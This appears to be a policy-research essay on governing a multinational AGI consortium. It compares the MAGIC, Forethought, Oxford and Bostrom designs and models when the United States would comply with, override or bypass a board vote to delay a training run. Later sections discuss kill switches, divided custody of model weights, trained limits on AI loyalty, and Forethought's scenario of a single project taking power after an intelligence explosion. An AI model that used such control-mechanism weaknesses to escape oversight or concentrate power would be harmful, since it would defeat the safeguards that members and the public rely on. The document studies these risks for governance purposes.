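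The argument for pooling is that the cost of training a model does not depend on how many people later use it. The memo projects that the cost of a leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, though it warns that the underlying estimates are unreliable. It also notes that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That number overstates the talent available to the bridge powers, because it includes people who have already left them for American companies.

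The blueprint leaves votes, vetoes and exit terms to the founders. It recommends oversight by member states and wide autonomy for the project's leaders, and it advises against a lengthy search for consensus. On Stone's account, executives with wide discretion are easy to influence, and when there are several leading states, they need formal rules to trust one another. The founders may therefore be unable to let the project move quickly and still trust one another.

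### Shares instead of seats

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that AGI be developed by one or more companies in which people and governments around the world could buy shares. In his main example, there is a single company, based in the United States, and ownership by any one country's investors is capped at a high level, such as 20 per cent.

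Owning shares would not necessarily bring control. Bostrom's example has three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share. If the founders held 1 per cent of all shares, each with 1,000 votes, and the rest were ordinary one-vote shares, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widespread.

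Even without any votes, the US government could, as the host, ban a product, halt the development of more advanced models or insist on vetting staff. In return it would promise not to nationalize the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Stone's theory gives reasons to doubt such a promise when the stakes are high, and Bostrom expects that the government would be strongly tempted to interfere. He hopes that politically influential shareholders would resist a seizure.

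He also suggests a more precise kind of kill switch, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send them coded messages. If nine countries held keys and the centres needed four messages, any six countries could shut the centres down by staying silent, but five could not.

Bostrom thinks his model would be quicker to set up than a treaty organization because it relies on existing property law. He concedes that other governments might find a joint public project more legitimate, and that they might not want the United States to tax the profits.

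### The designs side by side

| Design | Owner | Voting rule | Veto | Location | Exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Not specified; member states support it collectively | None given | None given | A neutral country such as Singapore | None given; non-members lose access to AI chips |
| Intelsat for AGI | Governments and private investors | By equity, with 52% for the US; two-thirds for major decisions | The US on all votes; any four founders on major decisions, in the main proposal only | Half the computing power in the US, half in other founding states | None given; terms for non-members depend on their standing |
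| Oxford blueprint | States other than the US and China | None given | None given | A few core facilities in member states | None given |
| Bostrom's model | Shareholders worldwide | By share, with different classes | The host government, by law | A US company in the main example, with data centres in several countries | Shareholders can sell |

None of the three intergovernmental designs specifies how a member could leave, what it could take with it, or who would keep a model it had helped pay for. These omissions make it hard to judge how good a member's outside option would be.

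### What governments had formed by late 2026

When Bostrom wrote in mid-2025, he knew of no frontier AGI project run by an international body or a national government. The official groups that governments have formed since then have other purposes.

The largest is Pax Silica, which the United States launched in December 2025. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) says it aims to build supply chains for AI, chips, minerals and energy that depend less on China. Its declaration, quoted in The Siasat Daily's *India joins US-led strategic alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026), calls a reliable supply chain "indispensable to our mutual economic security".

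Pax Silica had 24 members by late June 2026, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Its projects include a $50 million logistics platform in Panama and a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, calls it "very flexible". The membership list in The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes seven of the nine founders Forethought proposed, all but Canada and New Zealand. The United States has therefore already gathered most of the countries Forethought proposed, but for trade rather than joint control of AGI.

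CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported in September that the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI risks. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reports that the governments still had to settle the details two months later, and that President Trump told an Asia-Pacific summit he would not allow "globalist" regulation of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

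Trump's statement suggests that his administration would reject anything like MAGIC. It is less clear that he would object to a consortium in which the United States had 52 per cent of the votes.

### Computing power and outside options

How much each state needs a consortium depends on what it could build without one. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that in October 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other six G7 countries 79,000 combined. These figures are a year old, and all sides have been building more computing capacity. The EU plans five large centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027, which would still give it about half of what the United States had in 2025.

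The memo treats the United States and China as the only two countries that can keep developing frontier models by themselves. Models from the French company Mistral have come fairly close to the frontier for less money. Countries can also use *open models*, whose weights anyone can download, but the memo is inconsistent about how far these lag behind the best closed models. It gives the lag as more than six months in one place and as three months for certain capabilities in another.

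The United States therefore has by far the best outside option, and it can make other countries' options worse. The bridge powers would need advanced chips, and American companies sell most of them. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore and four other countries, but exempted companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Singapore was included even though it was a founding member of the American-led Pax Silica. A consortium at MAGIC's suggested neutral site might now need American permission to equip its laboratory.

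Some allies and partners have leverage over the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes machines for which chip factories currently have no substitute, and Taiwan's TSMC makes the most advanced chips. Forethought suggests that supplier countries could threaten to withhold such equipment, or to sell it to China, unless the United States shared control. That leverage may not last, because the United States could develop its own industry or buy enough chips to build AGI before its suppliers acted.

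## Predicted channels of control inside an AGI consortium

No multinational AGI consortium exists yet, so predictions about how a leading state would behave inside one must rely on its behaviour elsewhere. Stone attributes powerful states' informal influence to better information, immediate access to important staff and readier cooperation with their requests. Other states also defer to them, avoiding confrontation when their own key interests are not at stake. Deference would probably be weaker in an AGI consortium, because most governments would see their key interests at stake. The United States would probably keep its other advantages, especially if the project hires American companies and does much of its work in the United States.

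Stone's theory and the model by Malis and colleagues suggest six channels through which the United States could control a consortium it led, although Stone does not discuss AI.

| Channel | Opens if | Sign | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access to technical information | The leading state issues the security clearances or hosts the laboratory | Its officials know test results before other governments do | All members get the same results at the same time |
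| Influence on management's plans | Management drafts the proposals and can consult members privately | Plans change after private contacts, and the board then approves them unanimously | The board often amends or rejects plans the leading state supports |
| National law | Chips, contractors or staff fall under the leading state's jurisdiction | It grants or delays licences in step with disputes on the board | Licences follow fixed rules whatever happens on the board |
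| Emergency exceptions | The charter has a vague security clause, and the leading state supplies the intelligence | Exceptions cluster around projects it badly wants | Members reject its claims as often as similar claims from others |
| Evaluators who anticipate its wishes | Their contracts, careers or clearances depend on it | They are more lenient about training runs it wants | Evaluators who don't know what it wants reach the same verdicts |
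| A national programme | The treaty exempts military work, or nobody can check compliance | Spending on the programme rises when the leading state loses votes | The leading state closes it or opens it to inspection |

### Information and plans

At the IMF, the US director questioned the heads of missions before and after their trips, while other directors never saw the negotiators' brief. The equivalent in a consortium would be a government hearing test results from the developers before the board does. Forethought predicts unequal access in general terms. It thinks the United States might be reluctant to share technology with military uses, and suggests full technical access for a few founders and less for everyone else. I infer from Stone's theory that the United States would also know more than the other founders.

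Security clearances could leave some directors less informed than others without any change to the voting rules, because a director without clearance would have to vote based on someone else's summary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a reporting system for a purely American project. Technical teams would report to the project's board and to named officials in the US executive branch at regular intervals, whenever computing power grew by a set amount, and whenever a model showed any capability on a set list. If a consortium copied this system unchanged, the US government would learn of a problem as early as the board, while other governments would learn of it only through their directors.

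The US government already wants this kind of access to AI companies. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also heads President Trump's AI task force, which is considering mandatory reporting by developers. Clayton wants the government to be "informed" at each step. A consortium that hired the same companies would probably inherit their contacts with American officials.

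Formal rules granting equal access might not prevent this. Stone describes research by Vabulas and Snidal on chemical weapons control, where a formal monitoring body with many members exists alongside an informal club of powerful states that share confidential information. The Five Eyes countries could easily form such a club inside a consortium. Outsiders would have trouble detecting it until governments opened their archives.

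A powerful member would influence management's plans early, much as the United States shapes an IMF loan before the managing director submits it. This prediction is also an inference from Stone, but Intelsat offers a precedent. COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, had ordered the first satellite before the members signed their interim agreements. Washington then got the type of satellite it preferred for diplomatic and military reasons. Forethought notes that Intelsat's governing committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This could mean that Washington had settled matters beforehand, or just that the members agreed.

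*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports a more recent example from AI diplomacy, in which the chairman of an OECD expert group guided its debates towards a framework that the United States could accept. Governments then elaborated and adopted the group's draft.

The United States would need this channel less for decisions it could carry with its own votes. Forethought's draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for a list of major decisions, which does not include starting or delaying a training run. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could presumably make that decision openly. It would have more reason to work through management on matters such as the choice of contractor, which does require two-thirds.

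### Law and emergencies

Published proposals already predict some of the influence that would come from national law. Bostrom lists the powers of a host government, and Forethought warns that sharing military technology across borders could be legally difficult. Intelsat had this problem because American arms-export rules limited its access to technical information from military satellites. The further prediction that a government would use such laws to win disputes on a consortium's board is an inference. Washington's influence with the banks that South Korea needed in 1997 is only a loose parallel from the IMF's history.

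Chips would give the leading state leverage it could use repeatedly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations soon make them obsolete. A developer has to keep buying new ones to stay at the frontier, so a government that licenses exports can reconsider its decision every few years. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, the American restrictions of November 2026 also cover overseas data centres where Chinese organizations rent capacity.

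The US government also has powers over companies. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that under the Defense Production Act the president can compel companies to accept defence contracts and can control the distribution of materials, services and facilities. Full use of these powers might leave private developers without enough computing power to train frontier models, even without nationalization. Whether a president could do this without Congress or the courts is disputed. If the law allows it, Washington could deprive a consortium of its contractor by assigning the company more urgent work.

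Other members can also use national law as leverage. Forethought suggests that they could ban their citizens from working on AI projects in the United States or close their markets to American AI products. This channel therefore favours the leading state only to the extent that the project depends more on that state than on the other members.

The prediction about emergency exceptions comes from Stone's theory and the Fund's practice of lending far above its normal limits in "exceptional circumstances". A consortium's charter would probably need some emergency clause, because its members could not foresee every danger. The wording of that clause would matter a great deal. In trade law, for example, the GATT lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, a phrase that seems to let the member decide what is necessary.

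In a financial crisis, all the IMF's members can see that a country is running out of money. In an AI emergency, the evidence might come from one country's intelligence services, which would not want to reveal their sources. The other members would have to accept or reject the claim without seeing the evidence. Accepting it would not prove that power was the reason, since Kleine would expect governments to make exceptions for any member in serious trouble. A better test is whether a small member with an equally plausible claim gets the same treatment.

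### Evaluators and a national programme

Safety evaluators might favour the leading state without being asked, as World Bank staff seem to do on a small scale. This is an inference from a model by Malis and colleagues, who assume that the leading state cannot pass or block a project alone. If that state could block one, they would expect staff to adapt their recommendations fully to its wishes, and the other members would have no reason to join except in trivial cases. Forethought's plan comes close to that extreme because the United States could block any decision.

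The comparison with bank staff is limited because staff in the model gain whenever the board approves a project, whereas a consortium could pay its evaluators the same whatever they concluded. Evaluators would also suffer for missing a serious danger, which gives them a reason to be strict with everyone.

It matters who employs a consortium's evaluators. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reports that under the White House accord, the leading American AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. An independent committee to assess compliance is due to meet by 31 January 2027. If a consortium used the same auditors, those auditors might get most of their income from American companies. To check for favouritism, the members could give the same test results to evaluators in another country without telling them which government wanted the model.

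A national programme would give the United States an option outside the consortium, as the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund does outside the IMF. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers an American project that might resemble the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme, and leaves open whether it would include other countries. Forethought treats a US-only government project as one of the main alternatives to an international one. Members of the international project would stop training frontier models outside it without permission, so the prediction that the United States would keep a separate programme anyway is an inference. Intelsat is a precedent here too, since national armed forces kept their own classified satellite systems.

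Such a programme could give the United States influence even if it never trained a frontier model, because other members who knew that Washington had the staff, chips and legal powers ready would take this into account when they voted.

### A vote to delay a training run

Suppose a consortium's evaluators warn that its next model may be unsafe, and the board votes to delay the training run for six months. The United States believes a rival outside the consortium is ahead and wants the run to start on time.

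With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could have voted the delay down. Suppose instead that it has 40 per cent, the cap that Intelsat adopted in 1973. The other members could then pass the delay only with more than 50 of their 60 percentage points, or over five-sixths of their votes. If they did, the United States would have to defy nearly all its partners to start the run. The vote would also be some evidence against American influence over management, because in Stone's account that influence should have kept the proposal off the agenda.

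Compliance means waiting, which gives the rival another six months if it really is ahead. If it isn't, the United States loses little and probably gets a safer model.

*Override* means getting an exception from inside the consortium. Washington could ask management to propose one on security grounds, present its intelligence to the board and offer hesitant members something in return, such as a larger share of the profits. Washington would keep the consortium's money, staff and data centres. But partners who had lost on a safety question would have less reason to trust the rules, and if the evaluators were right, the run could do serious harm.

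*Bypass* means training the model in a national programme. The United States would pay the whole cost and lose its partners' help. Under Forethought's plan, the other founders could also keep the project's existing models encrypted and use the kill switches on its data centres. Forethought added both controls to guard against an American takeover.

An ally might never use a kill switch against the country that protects it militarily. Stone describes research by Marcoux and Urpelainen on environmental treaties, which found that states accept written penalties more readily when they are powerful enough to expect never to face them. The United States might agree to kill switches for the same reason. Allies that make chipmaking equipment could also withhold it, but that would reduce the supply of future chips without stopping the installed ones.

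The choice depends on how likely the United States thinks the rival is to be ahead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting brings it a loss of 100 if the rival is ahead and no loss otherwise. Starting the run early brings an expected loss of 15 from accidents, whoever runs it. An override adds 20 for damaged relations, and a bypass adds 45 for lost partners and resources.

| Chance that the rival is ahead | Expected loss from compliance | Loss from override | Loss from bypass | Choice | Choice if no override is possible |
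|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 35 | 60 | Comply | Comply |
| 50% | 50 | 35 | 60 | Override | Comply |
| 80% | 80 | 35 | 60 | Override | Bypass |

A consortium that refuses to make exceptions gets the delay it voted for if the United States is unsure whether the rival is ahead. But if the United States is nearly certain, it leaves because of the refusal and does the training run without the other members' supervision. Stone's theory predicts that the United States will override the vote when the stakes are high enough, while Ikenberry's logic predicts that it will comply. If the United States thought the rival was very probably ahead and waited anyway, that would be strong evidence for Ikenberry's view.

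The result depends on how American officials view the evaluators. If they thought the warning was exaggerated and put the expected loss from accidents at 5, they would override above a 25 per cent chance instead of 35. The other members could dispute that judgement, but would find the estimate of the rival's progress much harder to check. They could at least compare it with American officials' public statements. In November 2026 Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in developing its own chips, which would make a claim that China was ahead harder to believe.

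### Independent staff, publicity and judges

Suppose the consortium's evaluators have secure contracts, come from many countries and can examine the models without anyone's permission. The United States can no longer hope for a friendlier assessment, so it has to override the warning openly. If that raises the damage to relations from 20 to 40, the total harm from an override is 55. The United States would now wait if there were a 50 per cent chance that the rival is ahead, but it would still override the warning at 80 per cent.

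Independent evaluators would know a great deal about the consortium's model but little about the rival's. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that an American project should have a separate division to track adversaries' progress. A consortium could staff such a division from several countries, so that member states did not have to rely on American intelligence alone. The members' intelligence services might well refuse to share enough for this to work.

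Stone says the usual drawback of informal interference is bad publicity, so publishing the consortium board's votes and the reasons for every exception should increase the reputational damage from an override. These records would also let researchers study the board as Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis studied the IMF's. Their study of 3,111 board discussions, cited by Malis and colleagues, found that comments by the five most powerful members correlated with those countries' trade and aid interests.

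Publicity restrains a government only if the people it cares about disapprove of what it does. A president who rejects "globalist" regulation of AI, as Trump does, might gain support at home by publicly defying an international board. In that case, publishing the vote would make an override more attractive.

The United States might also insist on secrecy. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, states held the most sensitive stage of one AI negotiation behind closed doors at the request of the United States, which did not want the states' positions made public. A consortium would have better reasons than most organizations to keep some of its discussions secret. Publishing them after a few years would avoid some of the risk of secrecy, but officials in a hurry to start a training run might not worry much about later disclosure.

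A tribunal would change the United States' choice more than publicity would. If the charter specified when a dangerous run must wait, and a tribunal, not management, decided whether those conditions applied, the United States could no longer obtain an exception by persuading an executive. As the table's last column shows, it would then comply at a 50 per cent chance that the rival was ahead and leave at 80 per cent. Similarly, it used the WTO's court for years and disabled it when the rulings became too unwelcome.

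A tribunal might avoid ruling against a powerful member. Malis and colleagues cite research finding that the WTO's dispute settlement system has at times avoided ruling against the United States by leaving some of the legal questions undecided. A tribunal might also be too slow, since a six-month delay could be over before the judges had heard the case. The judges would also have to rely on the evaluators for the facts, so a tribunal would be of little use without independent technical staff.

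### A second leading power

The scenario changes most if the rival is China and China is a member, because the board's delay then applies to both countries. Waiting hurts the United States only if China carries on in secret, so the American decision depends on how likely officials think China is to cheat, rather than how likely it is to be ahead. If they put the chance of cheating at 20 per cent, they comply with the delay.

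Their estimate would depend on how well they could verify China's behaviour. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on advancing towards superintelligence, governed by a small executive council whose first members would be the United States and China. Each country would also check compliance by its own means. Cold War arms control worked similarly. The Soviet Union objected to inspections on its territory, so the two sides relied on satellites, aerial photography and other methods that did not need the other's cooperation. Photographs from above can show where large data centres are, but not what they are being used for.

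China would probably oppose any exception for the United States or demand one for itself, so an override would be much harder to get. If American officials thought China was very likely to be cheating, they would have little choice but to leave. Having a second leading power could therefore make compliance more likely if verification is good, but a complete break more likely if it is poor.

If the voting rules gave the United States and China each a veto, the outcome would depend on what happens when they fail to agree. China could hold up an American training run indefinitely if runs needed both powers' consent to start. If delays needed both powers' consent instead, each could stop the board from delaying its own runs.

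Disagreement among the consortium's leading members might give its staff some freedom. Malis and colleagues cite Copelovitch's finding that IMF staff have more autonomy when the Fund's five largest shareholders disagree. But the United States and China have many more conflicts over AI than the Fund's leading members have over finance, and each would fear that the other might capture management. Stone's theory therefore predicts that they would either bind the executive with detailed, transparent rules or agree to do much less together.

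Most of the proposals fit this prediction. The agreement with China at its centre would restrain development. Forethought's plan for joint development assumes that the United States would not accept China as a founder, and would invite China to join later. The exception is MAGIC, which proposes that the United States and China both champion a joint laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects even an inspection agency to consist of American allies without China, citing general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage.

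The two powers might also cooperate at the expense of everyone else. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes a channel outside any multilateral body. The understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI is even less formal. It appears in no written statement from their talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If both countries belonged to a consortium, they could settle its main decisions between themselves, as Washington and Brussels largely did at the end of the Uruguay Round. Smaller members would notice this if the board regularly approved what the two governments had already announced.

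## Whether the exchange holds when AI could shift power for good

In Stone's account, the United States shows restraint inside the IMF partly because it will need the other members again. A successful AGI consortium might remove that need. With a lasting advantage from AGI, the United States could break its promises and not need its partners afterward.

### What makes restraint worthwhile

A *repeated game*, in which the same players face the same choice again and again, shows why the need for partners matters. The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose cooperation brings the leading state 6 units a year, and it values each year at 0.9 of the year before. If it breaks the bargain, it makes a single gain of 20, but its partners never cooperate with it again. The future cooperation it would lose is worth

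6 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 6 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 54

This is more than 20, so the leading state keeps the bargain.

AI could raise the gain from breaking the bargain. If the gain is 200 instead of 20, restraint fails. AI could also make future cooperation count for less. If next year counts for only 0.5 of this one, future cooperation is worth 6, so even a gain of 20 outweighs it. The weight on next year includes the chance that officials will still need partners, so it can fall this low even if they are patient. If they value next year at 0.95 but see a 47 per cent chance each year that AI will make partners unnecessary, the combined weight is 0.95 × 0.53, or about 0.5.

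Officials would not know beforehand how much they stood to gain from breaking the bargain. If the leading state values a payoff next year at 0.9 times the same payoff this year, it breaks the bargain when it sees more than a 19 per cent chance that the gain will be 200 rather than 20.

Cooperation would be harder still if everyone knew the year in which the leading state would stop needing partners. The leading state would break the bargain four years before that date, because four more years of cooperation are worth only 18.6. Its partners would foresee this and stop cooperating by then, which would bring the end forward. The same reasoning would apply to each earlier end date, so cooperation would never begin. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive therefore helps hold a consortium together.

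The weaker members would also have less reason to take part. Under the earlier participation formula, a member would tolerate overrides in 20 per cent of years if it lost 30 from each one, but in only about 0.3 per cent of years if it lost 3,000.

A long future can also make agreement harder to reach. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) models states that first negotiate a deal and then have to enforce it. Caring more about the future makes the deal easier to enforce, but it also gives states a reason to bargain harder and delay agreement. The founders of an AGI consortium would face an extreme form of this problem if they thought its terms might settle the distribution of power permanently.

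### How one project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it. The project would have to decide whose authority its AI accepts, and the obvious choice is its own governing board. The AI might then improve itself so quickly that it far surpassed human abilities, a process known as an *intelligence explosion*. Forethought thinks the project might then be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries and stop anyone else from building a similar system. The board could still choose to share power, but nobody could force it to.

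How likely this outcome is depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project can do without outside help. Forethought doesn't claim to know any of these, but thinks nobody can rule out an explosion that is fast, long and concentrated in one project.

Other countries could try to restrain a single government by threatening war or withholding parts for chipmaking. A consortium would be harder to restrain because it would have more military power and could include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought still prefers a consortium, since its other members could resist if one government became authoritarian. But this protection works only if those members keep some power over the strongest member. Under Forethought's plan, the other members would depend on the two-thirds rule for major decisions just when the United States had the most to gain from breaking it.

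Forethought also wants the first arrangement to be temporary. Its draft treaty calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Renegotiation helped Intelsat's weaker members, but after AGI the United States might be stronger than ever, so the same kind of deadline could hurt its partners.

Countries that expected to become much weaker might act before that happened. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows how large, rapid shifts in power can lead to wars that leave both sides worse off. Because fighting destroys part of what the two sides want, some peaceful division is always better for both. But the rising state cannot commit to honouring that division once it is stronger. Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, finds a common mechanism of this kind in studies of several kinds of conflict.

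Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a rival would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war today but only 10 per cent once the leading state has AGI, and that war destroys a fifth of what is at stake. If the rival fights now, it can expect 48 per cent of the total every year (0.6 × 0.8). If the rival waits, the leading state can expect 72 per cent from a war (0.9 × 0.8), so it will leave the rival at most 28 per cent.

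If each year is valued at 0.9 times the year before, fighting now is worth 4.8 times one year's total to the rival. If the leading state instead gave the rival everything this year and 28 per cent from then on, the rival would get only 1 + 0.28 × 9 = 3.52, so no offer this year could prevent a fight. If the rival's chance of winning fell only to 40 per cent, it could keep at most 52 per cent in later years. The same offer for this year would then bring its total to 1 + 0.52 × 9 = 5.68, and it would accept.

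In a consortium, states try to negotiate over AI, the source of the shift in power. According to Powell, such bargaining can break down for the same reason: a concession makes the other side stronger, which leads to further demands.

### Why the leading state might still need others

The United States might find it hard to pull so far ahead. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether a leader in AI could dominate through economic growth alone. In its simplest model, growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, and output after *t* years is

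*Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* sets the pace. If *k* is 0.01, economies that start at 2 and 1 reach 10 and 1.67 after forty years, so the larger goes from twice the size of the smaller to six times. With ordinary growth at equal rates, it would stay at twice.

This model treats each economy as isolated. Countries that trade tend to grow together, so a country with less than half of world output could not outgrow the rest if the others traded among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought thinks AI could raise that to about 70 per cent if the American share grew as Britain's did in the industrial revolution. The United States and its allies together produce more than half, so they could outgrow everyone else sooner than the United States could outgrow its allies. The United States therefore has a reason to keep its allies for a time.

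The leading state would also need foreign suppliers, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut output to a third of its previous level. This would be a strong deterrent at normal rates of growth, but an economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months. The leading state might accept such a loss for lasting dominance, or use the threat of it to get better terms.

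Forethought is less sure how the leader could stop others from copying its technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly by copying American training techniques. Even if American AI did most of the world's intellectual work, many of the factories, workers and raw materials would be in other countries. American companies would compete to sell AI to German manufacturers, for example, and the new robots would be made in German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to block profitable sales against the wishes of companies and many voters.

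These domestic checks would fail if a small group took power and used obedient AI systems to run the government. Copying might also become harder. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argued that leaks and spying would decline sharply once AI systems did the research, because no people would know the secrets. On that view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the rest of the world if others did not attack it or cut off its trade.

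### Is AI research speeding itself up?

The danger to the bargain is greatest if AI progress feeds on itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In the version of their model that they compare with data, this happens if

return to research × effect of better AI on research × effect of better algorithms on AI > 1

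The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because they assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year. They estimate the effect of algorithms on AI at 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The remaining term must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that a model scoring one point higher must raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

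The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Anthropic staff have reported that AI makes them about four times as productive, a gain of ln(4)/16, or about 9 per cent, per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimate the gain. They conclude that AI progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration, though the effect of AI on research appears to be growing.

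This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. That would raise the return to research to ln(10)/ln(3), or 2.1, and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which is less than the 9 per cent above. But research effort may now be growing much faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

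Two staff members at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, co-wrote the paper. In a July note on an earlier version (METR 2026), they called its calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

More direct evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. A METR study, covered by The Decoder, tested six AI models on a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Successive improvements had made the training 33 times faster. The AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, made only small contributions to an already highly optimized version. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares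 such AI agents to robots that help with an apple harvest, since many observers think the agents pick only the low-hanging fruit.

An acceleration could also stall. If two steps in training a model use equal amounts of computing power and AI improves only one of them, even eliminating that step's use of computing power would only double overall efficiency. New algorithms may also need more computing power before they are useful. In that case, chip suppliers would keep their leverage because the United States would still need them. Domestic politics could also limit the supply of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

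American restraint depends on whether officials believe AI could bring permanent dominance. In an August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent. Such a speed-up would fall far short of permanent dominance. But if officials treated those figures as the chance of gaining 200 in the repeated game, they would break the bargain at 20 per cent and keep it at 8.

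### Commitments that do not need a future

If the leading state may soon stop needing its partners, the consortium needs safeguards that don't depend on members continuing to deal with each other. No consortium has tested such safeguards, so most claims about how they could fail are inferences.

One safeguard is *divided custody*, in which no member can use the project's models or data centres without the others. Under the six-of-nine rule in Forethought's plan, the Five Eyes countries would need only one more founder to decrypt a model. Computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it, so the government that controls the building might be able to copy it. American contractors would also know how to train a replacement. Kill switches could fail if the host government disabled them, or if the decisive advance took only weeks and the other founders could not agree in time.

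Placing assets abroad makes a seizure less rewarding, but in the repeated game, seizing half the prize would still bring 100, compared with the 54 that future cooperation is worth. To make seizure unprofitable, the partners would have to keep at least 73 per cent of the prize out of reach. Placing half the data centres abroad might fall far short of that, because a government needs only one copy of a model to run it elsewhere.

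The United States could also pay its partners in advance with money or chips, which it could not easily take back. A share of later profits is a weaker guarantee because the United States could stop honouring it. Chips, however, become obsolete, and a partner might use them to build a competing model. The shift in power may also be too large for any payment to make up for, as the example of the rival shows.

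Bostrom compares his reliance on influential shareholders to the way multinationals in unstable countries take on prominent local families as co-investors. But he thinks AGI companies may be more vulnerable to seizure than defence contractors, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people. The government could also compensate American shareholders and seize only the foreign stakes.

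Forethought's draft treaty would have the members limit what the AI will do, for instance by preventing it from being loyal to a single country or person. If this worked, it would protect the partners even after the United States stopped needing them. But the partners would need a way to check that the limit was there, and a government with full control of the model might be able to train it away, so this safeguard also depends on divided custody.

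Members could also try to slow the shift in power by developing AI in small steps and sharing each advance before starting the next. No single breach would then bring a gain as large as 200. Forethought wants its project to have a monopoly partly so that it can slow down during an intelligence explosion. Slowing down fails if a competitor outside the consortium is close behind, because the leading state would fear losing its lead by waiting.
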